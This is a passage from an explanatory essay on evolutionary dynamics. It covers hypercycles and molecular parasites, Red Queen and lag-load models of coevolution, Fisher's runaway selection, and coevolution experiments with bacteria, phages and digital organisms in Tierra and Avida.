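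In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem. With p = 1/2, growth per molecule is k/√x, which becomes infinite as the concentration x falls to zero, so in the equation no type can ever die out. Every type's guaranteed survival thus depends on another infinity, whereas a real strand that is very rare grows exponentially, at a finite rate. When they modelled the pairing itself, they found definite limits on how many types could coexist, and extra building blocks made coexistence harder. If one replicator's strands did not pair up in solution, it grew exponentially and absorbed every increase in the total concentration, even if it copied more slowly than its rivals.

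Nobody had demonstrated a true hypercycle by 2016, according to Szostak and colleagues. Nilesh Vaidya, Niles Lehman and colleagues came close in 2012 with a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as a catalyst. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* describes their design. The ribozyme is about 200 bases long and can assemble itself from four shorter strands. Its guide sequence recognises a target sequence on the pieces to be joined. Vaidya and colleagues divided the ribozyme into two pieces in three different ways, giving three pairs, and changed the guides and targets so that each assembled ribozyme joined the pieces of another pair and hardly ever its own. The three ribozymes formed a cooperative network, which grew faster than ribozymes that assembled copies of themselves.

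The experiment shows that cooperation among molecules can be advantageous. But each member of a hypercycle also copies itself, and the experimenters deliberately suppressed self-copying. The ribozymes also only joined fragments that the experimenters had supplied. The result therefore doesn't establish that the growth rate rises with the square of concentration.

### Full vessels and parasites

Kamimura and Kaneko simulated how crowding affects this kind of growth. They placed two types of molecule on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 sites, and each type could copy itself only next to a molecule of the other. Building blocks were unlimited, but each site could hold only one molecule. When copying was slow, the molecules had time to mix, and the reciprocal of their number fell in a straight line over time, as in Yakovenko's plots of world population. This hyperbolic growth continued until the grid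 was full.

When copying was fast, the molecules formed a solid cluster and only those near its edge had room to multiply. Their number rose with the square of time on a flat grid and with the cube of time in three dimensions, which corresponds to exponents of 1/2 and 2/3. The same reaction can thus have an exponent of 2 if the molecules move apart faster than they multiply, or 1/2 if they don't.

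A shortage of building blocks also stops the growth, but it can do so before one type has driven out the other. Suppose types A and B from the earlier example grow with p = 2 in a closed vessel that has material for 300 molecules. Growth stops with about 282 molecules of A and 18 of B, so B survives. If someone then replaces four-fifths of the mixture with fresh material before each new round, B ends the first of these rounds with about 4 molecules and the second with less than 1. Dilution ends the runaway growth by keeping the numbers from building up, but it also lets A finish driving B out. The breakdown of old molecules can have the same effect because, as *Nonequilibrium phase transitions in a model for the origin of life* describes, it returns them to the pool of building blocks.

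Parasites that arise by mutation within a hypercycle can destroy it. *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability* distinguishes two kinds. A selfish parasite receives help from the previous molecule but gives none to the next. A shortcut parasite helps a molecule further along the ring, skipping the members in between. Repeated shortcuts can reduce the ring to a single replicator.

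A selfish mutant can displace a molecule in the ring if it receives more help than that molecule does. Both depend on the same helper, so neither gains anything from being common, and the one that the helper copies better wins. Selection within the ring therefore favours the most efficient type, as it does when p = 1, even if that type is efficient only at taking help. If the selfish mutant wins, the next molecule loses its support and the ring collapses. Szostak and colleagues report an argument that selfish mutants are harmless because the rest of the ring grows too fast for them, but this is true of mutants that receive less help than their competitor, not of those that receive more.

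### What compartments change

*Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* describes how membranes can protect a hypercycle from parasites. If small bubbles enclose the molecules, a parasite ruins only the bubble that contains it. Selection within a bubble favours parasites, but bubbles without parasites grow and divide faster, so selection among bubbles removes them.

This raised the question of whether the ring was necessary. Szathmáry and László Demeter simulated bubbles that contained several competing templates and no hypercycle. When a bubble divided, chance gave its daughters different mixtures, and those with a good mixture multiplied faster. This was enough to keep all the templates, though Szostak and colleagues point out that such bubbles don't solve the copying-error problem for which Eigen had invented the hypercycle.

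Compartments also change the growth law. A cell doesn't divide faster just because there are many others like it, so while food lasts, the number of cells grows with an exponent of 1, whatever the exponent of the molecules inside. *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* makes this argument for molecules like von Kiedrowski's, which need compartments before a fitter type can displace the rest. For a hypercycle, compartments lower the exponent from 2 to 1, which makes it possible for a rare but more efficient newcomer to displace the others.

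Even without membranes, imperfect mixing weakens the lock-in. Rosas and Fontanari fixed their replicators in place on a 200 by 200 grid, where each could get help only from its neighbours. Slightly better mutants still failed to invade an established population, but much more productive ones often succeeded, because a small colony can be common in its own area even when it is rare on the grid as a whole.

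### Hosts and parasites after 240 rounds

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) let RNA evolve in water droplets suspended in oil. They started with a single type of RNA, about 2,000 bases long, which carried the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA. The droplets also contained the machinery that bacteria use to make proteins, so the system was far more advanced than anything at the origin of life. Copying errors produced variants. Some lost most of the gene and became parasites, which could multiply only with an enzyme made from another RNA.

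Each round lasted five hours at 37°C. The researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them hard, so that they merged and split. To persist, the RNA had to multiply about fivefold per round on average, however fast it could grow for a few minutes. Over 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours, the total multiplication was about 10^168-fold.

For much of the experiment, different lineages dominated in turn. In roughly the last 50 rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted fairly steadily. The enzyme from one host could copy all five. When the researchers restarted the experiment with one RNA isolated from each lineage, four persisted for at least 22 rounds and one host soon disappeared. Two further runs also produced several lasting lineages, but both began with droplets from around round 75 of the first run, so they don't show that the early stages would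 repeat.

In the equation that Mizuuchi and colleagues used to simulate the network, each RNA's growth is proportional to its own concentration multiplied by that of the RNAs whose enzymes copy it, with a limit on the total RNA in each droplet. Far below that limit, growth has an exponent of 2, yet the most common host did not drive out the rest. Removing RNAs from the simulation one at a time suggested that the parasites helped the hosts coexist. Without the parasite that specialised in the second host, that host drove out the first. Without the other parasite, which all three hosts' enzymes could copy, the first host drove out the second, and the specialised parasite then died out.

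Laboratory experiments have confirmed only part of this. When the researchers left out the second host, its parasite disappeared as predicted, but in the other trials the missing RNA soon reappeared, probably through contamination or new mutations. A follow-up, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, found in simulations that a host and a parasite could persist together under a wider range of copying rates than two hosts could.

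## Species that are each other's environment

The RNA lineages in Mizuuchi's droplets survived or vanished depending on which others were present. Plants and animals similarly depend on each other, since most of what a species eats, flees from or competes with is also alive and evolving. The continual adaptation that results is known as Red Queen dynamics. Biologists have argued for fifty years about whether it goes on forever, stops or runs out of control.

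### Van Valen's law

The biologist Leigh Van Valen started the argument in 1973 with *A New Evolutionary Law*. He collected the lifespans of fossil genera and families in many kinds of organism, from plankton to mammals. For each kind, he plotted how many had survived to each age, with the count on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a straight line, so a fixed share of the survivors disappeared in each interval. If half the genera die out within 10 million years, half of the rest die out in the next 10 million. The share differed between clams and mammals, but among clams an old genus was as likely to go extinct as a new one.

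This is odd if selection steadily improves its products, because an old genus has had longer to improve. Peliti, in *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution*, proves that average fitness can never fall on a fixed fitness landscape if there is no mutation and the population is large enough for luck not to matter. Suppose half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, so the average is 1.5. After one generation, the fitter type makes up two-thirds of the population and the average is 1.67. The average keeps rising towards a limit of 2.

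Van Valen answered that the landscape does change, because other species change it. He assumed that a community has a roughly constant supply of energy, so whatever one species gains, the others must lose. Each species therefore has to adapt just to keep its share. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

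Later fossil studies have found evidence against Van Valen's law, much of it collected in *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013). Foraminifera, single-celled plankton with shells, have an excellent fossil record for the last 65 million years. Many of their genera that arose after mass extinctions were short-lived, so extinction risk was high for young genera, then fell, and rose again as they aged. Among marine animals, by contrast, genera that survived a mass extinction or arose just after it lasted longer than later ones. Large mammals and top predators have been especially prone to extinction, so the risk can also change when a group evolves a new way of life. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) is much more favourable to Van Valen's ideas, but it too calls the law controversial. A related pattern may have more support. *Laws of macroevolutionary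 expansion* finds that the spread of species across a region is usually "memoryless" in the same way as survival in Van Valen's law.

Even a straight line wouldn't establish the Red Queen as its cause. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions that struck at random, and killed old and new genera alike, would produce the same line. Vermeij and Roopnarine doubt that other organisms cause much extinction. The convincing cases come mainly from islands and lakes. Species that people introduce to continents rarely eliminate native ones, which tend to survive somewhere the newcomer is absent or ineffective. Humans are the great exception. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, every major mass extinction appears to have had a physical trigger. But groups often diversify rapidly after such events, which suggests that competitors had been holding them back. *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals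 both abiotic and biotic drivers* finds that neither the Red Queen nor the physical environment dominated in the 250-million-year history of crocodiles and their extinct relatives.

Van Valen's explanation has outlived much of his evidence. Whether it can work, and for how long, is a question about models.

### Lag load

The Norwegian biologist Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith published the best-known model in 1984. It uses a quantity called lag load, which Maynard Smith had introduced in 1976 and which measures how far a species is from the best it could do in its present surroundings. One way to write it is

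L = ln(W_best / W)

where W is the species' average fitness and W_best is the fitness of the best attainable design. A species at 90% of the best has a lag load of about 0.1, and one that has reached the peak has a lag load of zero.

The model assumes that selection works faster the further a species is from its peak, so a species closes its gap at a rate k·L. Each advance by one species also moves the peaks of the others. If the physical environment stays constant, the lag load of species i changes according to

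dLᵢ/dt = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ·kⱼ·Lⱼ − kᵢ·Lᵢ

where the sum covers all the other species, and βᵢⱼ is the amount by which one unit of progress in species j increases the lag load of species i.

To see what this implies, suppose that all species are alike and have the same lag load. Let b be the sum of the βs that act on any one of them. The equation becomes

dL/dt = k·(b − 1)·L

If b is below 1, lag loads shrink towards zero and evolution stops, which is stasis. If b equals 1, each species loses exactly as much ground as it gains, so L stays constant and evolution continues at the steady rate k·L. If b is above 1, every species falls further behind although it evolves faster and faster. For example, let each species close 10% of its gap every thousand years, and let each β be 0.1:

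| Species in the community | b | Lag load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | halves every 69,000 years |
| 11 | 1.0 | stays constant |
| 12 | 1.1 | doubles every 69,000 years |

Van Valen's assumption that one species' gain equals the total loss of the others corresponds to b = 1. But the equation on its own gives no reason why b should be exactly 1, and even a slight difference from 1 leads to stasis or ever-growing lag.

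Stenseth and Maynard Smith solved this problem by letting the number of species vary. When lag loads grow, species die out, and the survivors have fewer others to keep up with, so b falls. In the example, suppose that immigration and the origin of new species would fill the region with 15 species if no species lagged. Then b would be 1.4, lag loads would rise, and extinctions would reduce the community towards 11 species, where b is 1. There the lag load settles at the value at which extinctions balance arrivals, and evolution continues at a steady rate. If the region has room for only nine species, b never exceeds 0.8 and the community ends in stasis.

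Only the case with b above 1 accelerates, and the acceleration is mostly in how far the species fall behind. The growth is exponential, with a feedback exponent of 1, so no lag load becomes infinite in finite time. Evolution also can't keep speeding up in proportion to the lag for long, because selection needs heritable differences and mutation supplies them at a limited rate.

Lag load also doesn't distinguish harm from opportunity, because it rises both when a species' fitness falls and when other species create an opportunity that raises the best fitness it could attain. The first flowers with nectar would have increased the lag load of many insects without harming any of them. In a community where species kept creating such opportunities, b could stay above 1 while every species became better off.

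### Asymmetry and slow responses

Stenseth and Maynard Smith showed that both stasis and endless evolution were possible, but could not say which ecological relationships would lead to which. Nordbotten and Stenseth (2016) addressed this question in *Asymmetric ecological conditions favor Red-Queen type of continued evolution over stasis*. They derived evolution from how populations grow and affect one another instead of assuming the βs. Communities with only symmetric interactions mostly end in stasis. Communities with asymmetric interactions, such as those between predators and prey or hosts and parasites, can have either outcome, and greater asymmetry makes continued evolution more likely.

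Two bird species that eat the same seeds both benefit if their beaks become more different, so selection moves them apart until they hardly compete and the pressure disappears. A parasite and its host, however, have opposite interests. The parasite does better when its surface proteins fit the host's cells, and the host does better when they don't, so whenever the fit suits one, selection favors change in the other.

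A different kind of asymmetry, in the strength of selection, works against a lasting race. Brockhurst and colleagues expect Red Queen dynamics where selection is about equally strong on both sides. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, while a rabbit that loses dies, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Biologists call this the life-dinner principle. A lasting race therefore seems to need opponents with opposite interests and similar stakes.

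Asymmetry, where competitors affect each other unequally, doesn't guarantee endless evolution, either. In the asymmetric simulations in *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space*, most randomly chosen settings lead to a stable community, though some produce permanent cycles. *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models* (2024) slowly adds new strains to a simulated community. After an initial adjustment, the strains keep replacing one another and a newcomer's chance of establishing itself stops shrinking. On a fixed fitness landscape, that chance would keep falling as the residents approached their peaks.

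The speed of the response can decide the outcome even when only one species evolves. The basic example in *Coupled Fast and Slow Feedbacks Lead to Continual Evolution* (Wortel, Peters and Stenseth, 2019) is a species that can live on either of two hosts. Individuals that choose the same host find mates more easily, so a host is a better choice when more individuals choose it. But one of the hosts slowly develops defences when many individuals use it. Eventually its users do so badly that the population switches to the other host. The unused defences then decay, and the population switches back.

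Wortel and colleagues proved that this cycle continues indefinitely if the defences and the mutations are slow enough compared with population growth. In one of their simulations, it persisted with a rate of 0.0005 for changes in the defences and 0.00005 for mutation. When both were 200 times faster, the population settled at a constant mixture and evolution stopped. A quick response from the surroundings can therefore stop evolution, because it is a slow response that lets each change go too far before it is corrected.

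#### How many communities keep running?

Vermeij and Roopnarine used a three-species game to try to estimate how common Red Queen dynamics should be. Each species has one trait and affects each of the other two. Each of these six effects pushes the other species' trait either in the same direction as the change that caused it or in the opposite direction, so there are 2^6, or 64, possible games. A change in one trait starts the game, and the others then respond in turn. Only three games keep all three traits moving in one direction forever. In another eight, the species that started the game stands still while the others keep changing. In the remaining 53, every trait moves back and forth or stays put.

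Vermeij and Roopnarine conclude that fewer than 5% of three-species communities should follow the Red Queen. That number is hard to take literally, because their game gives all effects the same strength and counts each arrangement once, although some are surely far more common in nature than others. The game also counts a trait that moves back and forth as stasis, because its long-run average doesn't change, but many biologists would call such a cycle a Red Queen process. *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system* notes that the term originally suggested an unbounded race but now also covers oscillations. Vermeij and Roopnarine's narrower claim, that interactions between species don't inevitably produce progress in one direction, is easier to defend.

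The fossil record also contains many species whose form hardly changed, sometimes for millions of years. This fits stasis, although fossils rarely preserve the immune systems and toxins that would decide many of these races.

### Coupled landscapes

The lag-load model describes each species only by how far it is from its peak. In 1991, Stuart Kauffman, who proposed the adjacent possible, and the biologist Sönke Johnsen published a model that includes the landscapes themselves. Biologists call it the NKC model after its three main parameters. Each species has N genes, each in one of two states. A gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state, on K other genes of the same species, and on C genes of each species it interacts with. The model draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of those states, and a species' fitness is the average of its genes' contributions.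 Species take turns changing one gene and keep the change only if it raises their fitness.

A bat and a moth illustrate the idea, with payoffs chosen by hand instead of at random. The bat has one gene that sets its call to a high or low pitch, and the moth has one gene that tunes its ears to high or low. The bat catches more when the moth can't hear it. If both start on low, the bat gains by switching to high, the moth then gains by retuning to high, the bat returns to low, and the moth follows. These four changes bring both back to where they began, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

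The bat could also have a second gene, for its own ears, which it needs to hear its echoes. If its call and ears match, the bat's fitness is 0.8 when the moth can't hear it and 0.6 when the moth can. If they don't match, its fitness is 0.3. A bat with low calls and ears tuned to low, facing a moth also tuned to low, has a fitness of 0.6. Changing both genes would raise it to 0.8, but changing either one alone would lower it to 0.3. The bat therefore stays as it is, and the moth gains nothing by changing. Coevolution stops because the bat's genes depend on each other, and K measures this dependence.

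In the full model, K determines how many resting places there are, meaning combinations in which neither species can gain by changing one gene. Two species with ten genes each, for example, have about a million possible combinations of states between them. If K is 0, each gene has one better state, given what the other species is like, so the chance that all ten of a species' genes are in their better states is 1 in 1,024. The chance that this holds for both species is about one in a million, so there is one resting place on average. If K is 9, a species rests when its present design is better than the ten designs one gene away, which has a chance of 1 in 11. The chance that both species rest is 1 in 121, so there are nearly 8,700 resting places on average.

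The coupling C determines how much one species disturbs the other. When one species changes a gene, the model redraws on average C of the other's ten contributions. With C = 1, a species at a peak often stays there after its partner moves, but with C = 10, each move replaces the whole landscape. Kauffman and Johnsen found that species froze quickly when K was larger than C times the number of species each one interacted with. When K was smaller, they kept changing for a very long time.

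This constant change brings no progress, because fitness can never exceed 1 in this model and species that keep disturbing one another have a lower average fitness than they reach once they settle. Kauffman and Johnsen found the highest sustained fitness near the boundary between the two regimes, where communities only just freeze. There, a single change sometimes set off a few others and sometimes an avalanche through the whole community. They suggested a connection to the mix of small and large extinctions in the fossil record, but this is speculative because the model's avalanches consist of adaptations rather than deaths.

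### Fisher's runaway

The clearest runaway process in evolutionary theory takes place within a single species. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed it in the early twentieth century to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Suppose some females prefer males with longer tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails from the father, and their daughters tend to inherit the preference from the mother, so the genes for long tails and the genes for the preference occur together more often than by chance. When long-tailed males win more mates, the genes for the preference spread too, and long-tailed males then win even more mates.

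In 1981 the biologist Russell Lande turned this into equations. In a simplified form, let T be the average tail length beyond what is best for survival, and P the average strength of the preference:

dT/dt = ½·V·(a·P − c·T)

dP/dt = ½·R·(a·P − c·T)

Here a·P is the mating advantage of a longer tail and c·T is its survival disadvantage. V is the amount of heritable variation in tail length, R measures how strongly genes for tail and preference occur together, and the factor of one half appears because only males have the tail. Selection does not act directly on the preference, which changes only because it is inherited along with the tail.

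The term in brackets, D = a·P − c·T, is the net push towards longer tails. Multiplying the second equation by a and the first by c, then subtracting, gives

dD/dt = ½·(a·R − c·V)·D

When a·R is less than c·V, the push dies away and the tail stops at a length where its attractiveness exactly offsets its danger. When a·R is greater, the push grows. For example, with V = 1, a = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the threshold is R = 0.2. If R is 0.1, the push halves every 277 generations, and if R is 0.4, it doubles every 139 generations.

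Some evidence supports the link that R describes. In an experiment published in 1994, Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred stalk-eyed flies for 13 generations, choosing only males with long eye-stalks in some lines and only males with short ones in others. They did not select females for their mating preferences, but females in the short-stalked lines still came to prefer short-stalked males.

The equation for D is linear, so the positive feedback produces exponential growth rather than a finite-time singularity. Fisher recognised that the growth was exponential when he described the speed of the runaway as proportional to the development already attained. A finite-time singularity would require the link between the genes, or the advantage of a given preference, to grow stronger as tails got longer, and in practice both are likely to weaken.

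Lower survival and the effort of choosing usually stop the process well before that. The survival penalty c·T is realistic only for modest tails, and a bird whose tail is too long for it to take off will leave no offspring, however attractive it is. Strong selection also uses up heritable variation, after which the tail can lengthen only as fast as new mutations arise. A female who inspects ten males spends time and risks meeting a predator, so selection acts against the preference itself. If this reduces the average preference by a fraction m in each generation, a runaway requires ½·(a·R − c·V) to be greater than m. In the example with R = 0.4, a reduction of just over half a percent per generation is enough to prevent it. Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski found in 1995 that when choosing lowers a female's fitness but a runaway still occurs, preference and ornament can repeatedly rise and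 then decline.

### Escalation, chase and cycling

Brockhurst and colleagues sort races between species into three types, according to what selection rewards.

| Type | What selection rewards | Example | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | having more of a trait than the opponent | camellias with thick fruit walls, weevils with long snouts | both traits increase until costs stop them |
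| Chase | being different from the opponent (victim) or similar to it (attacker) | pine cones and the bills of crossbills | both keep moving, with no fixed direction |
| Cycling | being rare (victim) or matching the commonest victim (attacker) | freshwater snails and parasitic worms | the same types become common and rare in turn |

Cycling can't accelerate without limit, because the changing quantities are population shares, which stay between 0 and 100%. The swings can still be large. Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair (2024), in *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics*, analysed two sexually reproducing species in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. In some cases, both species repeatedly come arbitrarily close to having a single type each. Diversity always returns if, in every pair of types (one from each species), at least one species could gain by changing.

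A chase has no such ceiling, but there is no reason for it to speed up either. *A host-pathogen coevolution model* (Alfaro, Lavigne and Roques, 2024) simulated hosts and pathogens with two traits each. When no combination of traits was best for the hosts in the pathogen's absence, the hosts' traits changed in a straight line away from the pathogen's, which followed at a constant distance and speed. When one combination was best, hosts did too badly far from it to keep moving away, and the traits of both circled it. Both results depended on an added assumption that hosts do better when they resemble the average host. Without it, the hosts spread out into a ring around the pathogen and no chase began.

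Escalation is the only one of the three that looks like progress. *Less Is More* recounts an early example that Charles Darwin described in 1862. A Madagascan orchid keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur about 30 cm long, and Darwin predicted that there was a moth with a tongue nearly as long. A longer tongue helps the moth reach the nectar, but the moth pollinates the orchid better if it has to push deep into the flower, so each species gains if its own tongue or spur is slightly longer than the other's.

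Whether such a race accelerates depends on what "slightly longer" means. Let x and y be the two lengths, and suppose each side evolves towards a length that exceeds the other's by a fixed margin s:

dx/dt = k·(y + s − x)

dy/dt = k·(x + s − y)

Once the two are level, each grows linearly at the rate k·s, with an exponent of 0. If each side needs to exceed the other by a fixed percentage, the margin grows with length and the race becomes exponential. An exponent above 1 would require the useful percentage to rise as the traits became larger, so that a moth with a 30 cm tongue needed a bigger relative advantage than one with a 3 cm tongue. There seems to be no reason to expect this, and the burden of growing and carrying the trait works against it.

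Brockhurst and colleagues write that an escalation can end in a stable balance, the extinction of one side, or a retreat once the traits do more harm than good. Retreats are harder to document, but some populations of poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them have mismatched levels of toxin and resistance, which may be a sign of retreat. Escalation and cycling can also occur together. Wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it seem to escalate when researchers compare populations across large areas, but to cycle within a single population.

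Vermeij and Roopnarine argue, however, that escalation resumes when organisms have more energy, because they can then improve one ability without giving up another. They reject Van Valen's idea of a constant energy supply on the same grounds. The concentration of phosphate in seawater, which limits how much marine life can grow, was nearly seven times as high in the last 145 million years as in the preceding 400 million. Plants and fungi caused part of the increase in nutrients by breaking down rock on land, as did burrowing animals by stirring up the seabed. In such periods even enemies can improve together, and each species gets more support from its surroundings as the others become more active. But according to Vermeij and Roopnarine, these increases came in steps, and changes in climate or the movement of continents had to trigger them.

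## Coevolution experiments with bacteria, viruses and computer programs

Climate, nutrients and rival species all changed together over the last 145 million years, and researchers cannot rerun that history with one of them held constant. They can make such comparisons with bacteria, viruses and computer programs, which reproduce fast enough for experiments. They can keep the surroundings fixed, add an opponent, or stop the opponent from evolving.

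### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each in its own flask of broth with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh broth. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and use up the glucose. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them, so evolved bacteria can compete with their ancestors. Fitness is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by their ancestors' growth rate in such a competition, so bacteria with a fitness of 1.5 double three times while their ancestors double twice.

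Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formulas:

Curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007·t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095

where w is average fitness and t is the number of generations. Both curves slow down, but the first can never exceed 1.70 and the second has no upper limit. (Biologists call the first curve "hyperbolic", but it is unrelated to hyperbolic growth, which speeds up.)

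| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves stay within about 2% of each other from generation 5,000 to 40,000. But when Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski used only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new contests with nine of the populations and found that fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the curve with a ceiling 1.3%. Extrapolation can therefore work well over tens of thousands of generations when the surroundings don't change.

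Under the power law, fitness growth slows rather than running away, even though no ceiling is visible. The rate of improvement is proportional to w^(−9.5), where w is fitness, so the feedback exponent is about −9.5. Each 10% gain in fitness cuts the rate of further improvement by about 60%. Fitness doubles after roughly 286,000 generations, or about 120 years of daily transfers, but the next doubling takes more than 400 million generations.

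Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski's model produces the same kind of slowdown from two causes. A useful mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit, and competition between lineages with different useful mutations eliminates many of those mutations. A higher mutation rate helps only a little. Three of the nine populations evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the rest and were the fittest at every test, but a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only about 5%. Another population had the lowest fitness and the smallest gains, though its low fitness should have left it more room to improve. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its earlier mutations had reduced its evolvability, its capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

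The long-term slowdown also appears when fitness is calculated per daily growth cycle instead of per generation, as Fink and Manhart (2026) found in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. Switching measures altered the ranking of the populations at almost every time point and changed which population was fittest overall.

### The flask where bacteria learned to eat citrate

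The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations did so until about generation 31,500, when bacteria in one flask began to live on it.

Citrate use might have required a single extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary one that worked only because of earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Trillions of cells from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users, but some later samples did. At least one preparatory mutation must therefore have arisen by about generation 20,000. In Kauffman's terms, citrate use was outside the ancestor's adjacent possible and became part of the later population's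 only through its particular history.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that descendants of the first citrate users came to dominate the flask and then diversified, because nothing else was using citrate. After 30 years, the ability to use it had still appeared in only one of the twelve populations. Nobody could have predicted this change from the fitness curve, so it counts as a discontinuity in the strict sense. But it didn't lead to runaway growth. The population grew larger and then reached a new limit, because each flask receives a fixed amount of citrate as well as glucose.

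Lenski and colleagues also excluded the citrate users from the later fitness measurements. The success of these bacteria depends so strongly on how crowded the flask is and how common they are that the standard competition test no longer gives a meaningful result. The exclusion was technically justified, but it means that the smooth power law describes only populations in which no such break has occurred.

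### A virus with a fixed or an evolving host

In the basic version of Lenski's experiment, the bacteria have no enemies. In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They compared the phage facing an evolving host with the same phage facing a host that stayed the same.

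The researchers started twelve cultures. In six, they transferred 1% of the mixture to fresh broth every two days, so both the bacteria and the virus could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria with chloroform and transferred only the virus, adding bacteria of the original strain each time. After 12 transfers, they sequenced the viruses' genomes and measured how far each population had diverged from its ancestor, giving more weight to mutations that had become common. The average distance was 22.7 with an evolving host, about twice the 11.1 with a fixed one.

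Four genes, all probably involved in attaching to bacteria, account for roughly four-fifths of the difference. Most of the other genes evolved at similar speeds in both treatments. This supports the view that selection by the host caused the difference, because faster reproduction or more frequent copying errors would have affected the whole genome.

Coevolution also made the results harder to predict. With a fixed host, the virus populations evolved in much the same way, and differences between them made up only 6% of all the genetic variation, compared with 45% when the host evolved too. None of the viruses that had adapted to the fixed host could infect the bacteria that had coevolved in the other flasks.

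*Ongoing phenotypic and genomic changes in experimental coevolution* reports a larger ratio for *E. coli* and the phage Qβ. Over 54 daily transfers, the phage accumulated mutations 3.4 times as fast with a coevolving host as when it was given fresh bacteria each day.

Both ratios compare speeds, though, and evolution can be faster without accelerating. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that evolution in a static environment tends to slow as a population approaches a fitness peak, which may explain some of the gap. An opponent could prevent this slowdown by moving the peak, which would raise the ratio even if the coevolving virus kept a constant pace.

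### When resistance becomes too expensive

In many early experiments, the arms race between bacteria and viruses was short. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews experiments in which it lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is a new defence followed by a successful counter-attack. The bacteria changed the surface molecule the virus attached to, and the virus couldn't evolve a way round the change. Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that the two sides are unequal because bacteria have many ways to change such a molecule.

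The bacterium and virus that Paterson and colleagues used can keep coevolving for much longer, but the arms race changes. At first it escalates, as bacteria evolve to resist more kinds of virus and viruses evolve to infect more kinds of bacteria. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that this escalation slows over time, which they attribute to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. For example, a bacterium that resists many viruses may absorb food less efficiently, and eventually resistance to one more kind of virus does it more harm than good.

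The two sides continue to evolve after that, but without general improvement. Hall and colleagues found that fluctuating selection, which favours different types at different times, persisted and became more important. They expect the same shift in many other arms races, since biologists have found similar trade-offs in many species. People can also cause such fluctuations outside the laboratory. Wortel and colleagues mention flu vaccination, where next season's vaccine targets this year's common viruses.

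### Tierra and Avida

With computer programs, a researcher can record every mutation and replay any part of the history. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) names Tierra as one of the first such systems. The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra around 1990 and started it with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. The program's descendants competed for processor time in a shared memory. Shorter programs soon appeared that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' copying code, and other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites.

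Tierra produced new adaptations early on, but this didn't last, and getting artificial evolution to keep producing them remains a problem. One likely reason Tierra's didn't continue is that its programs had little to do except copy themselves. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so selection favours removing instructions more than adding new abilities.

A later system, Avida, gives programs other tasks. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues used it in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) to test whether parasites make their hosts more complex. A host obtained resources by computing any of nine logic functions. A function's complexity was the smallest number of basic operations needed to compute it, from one to five. More complex functions earned no extra reward. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then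 took 80% of the host's processor time.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. All the hosts began with one of the two simplest functions. The hardest function, which takes nearly 20 precisely coordinated instructions, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without. However, in an earlier Avida study without parasites, 23 of 50 populations evolved it when programs earned larger rewards for harder functions. Both an evolving opponent and a well-designed, fixed set of rewards can therefore push a population towards complexity.

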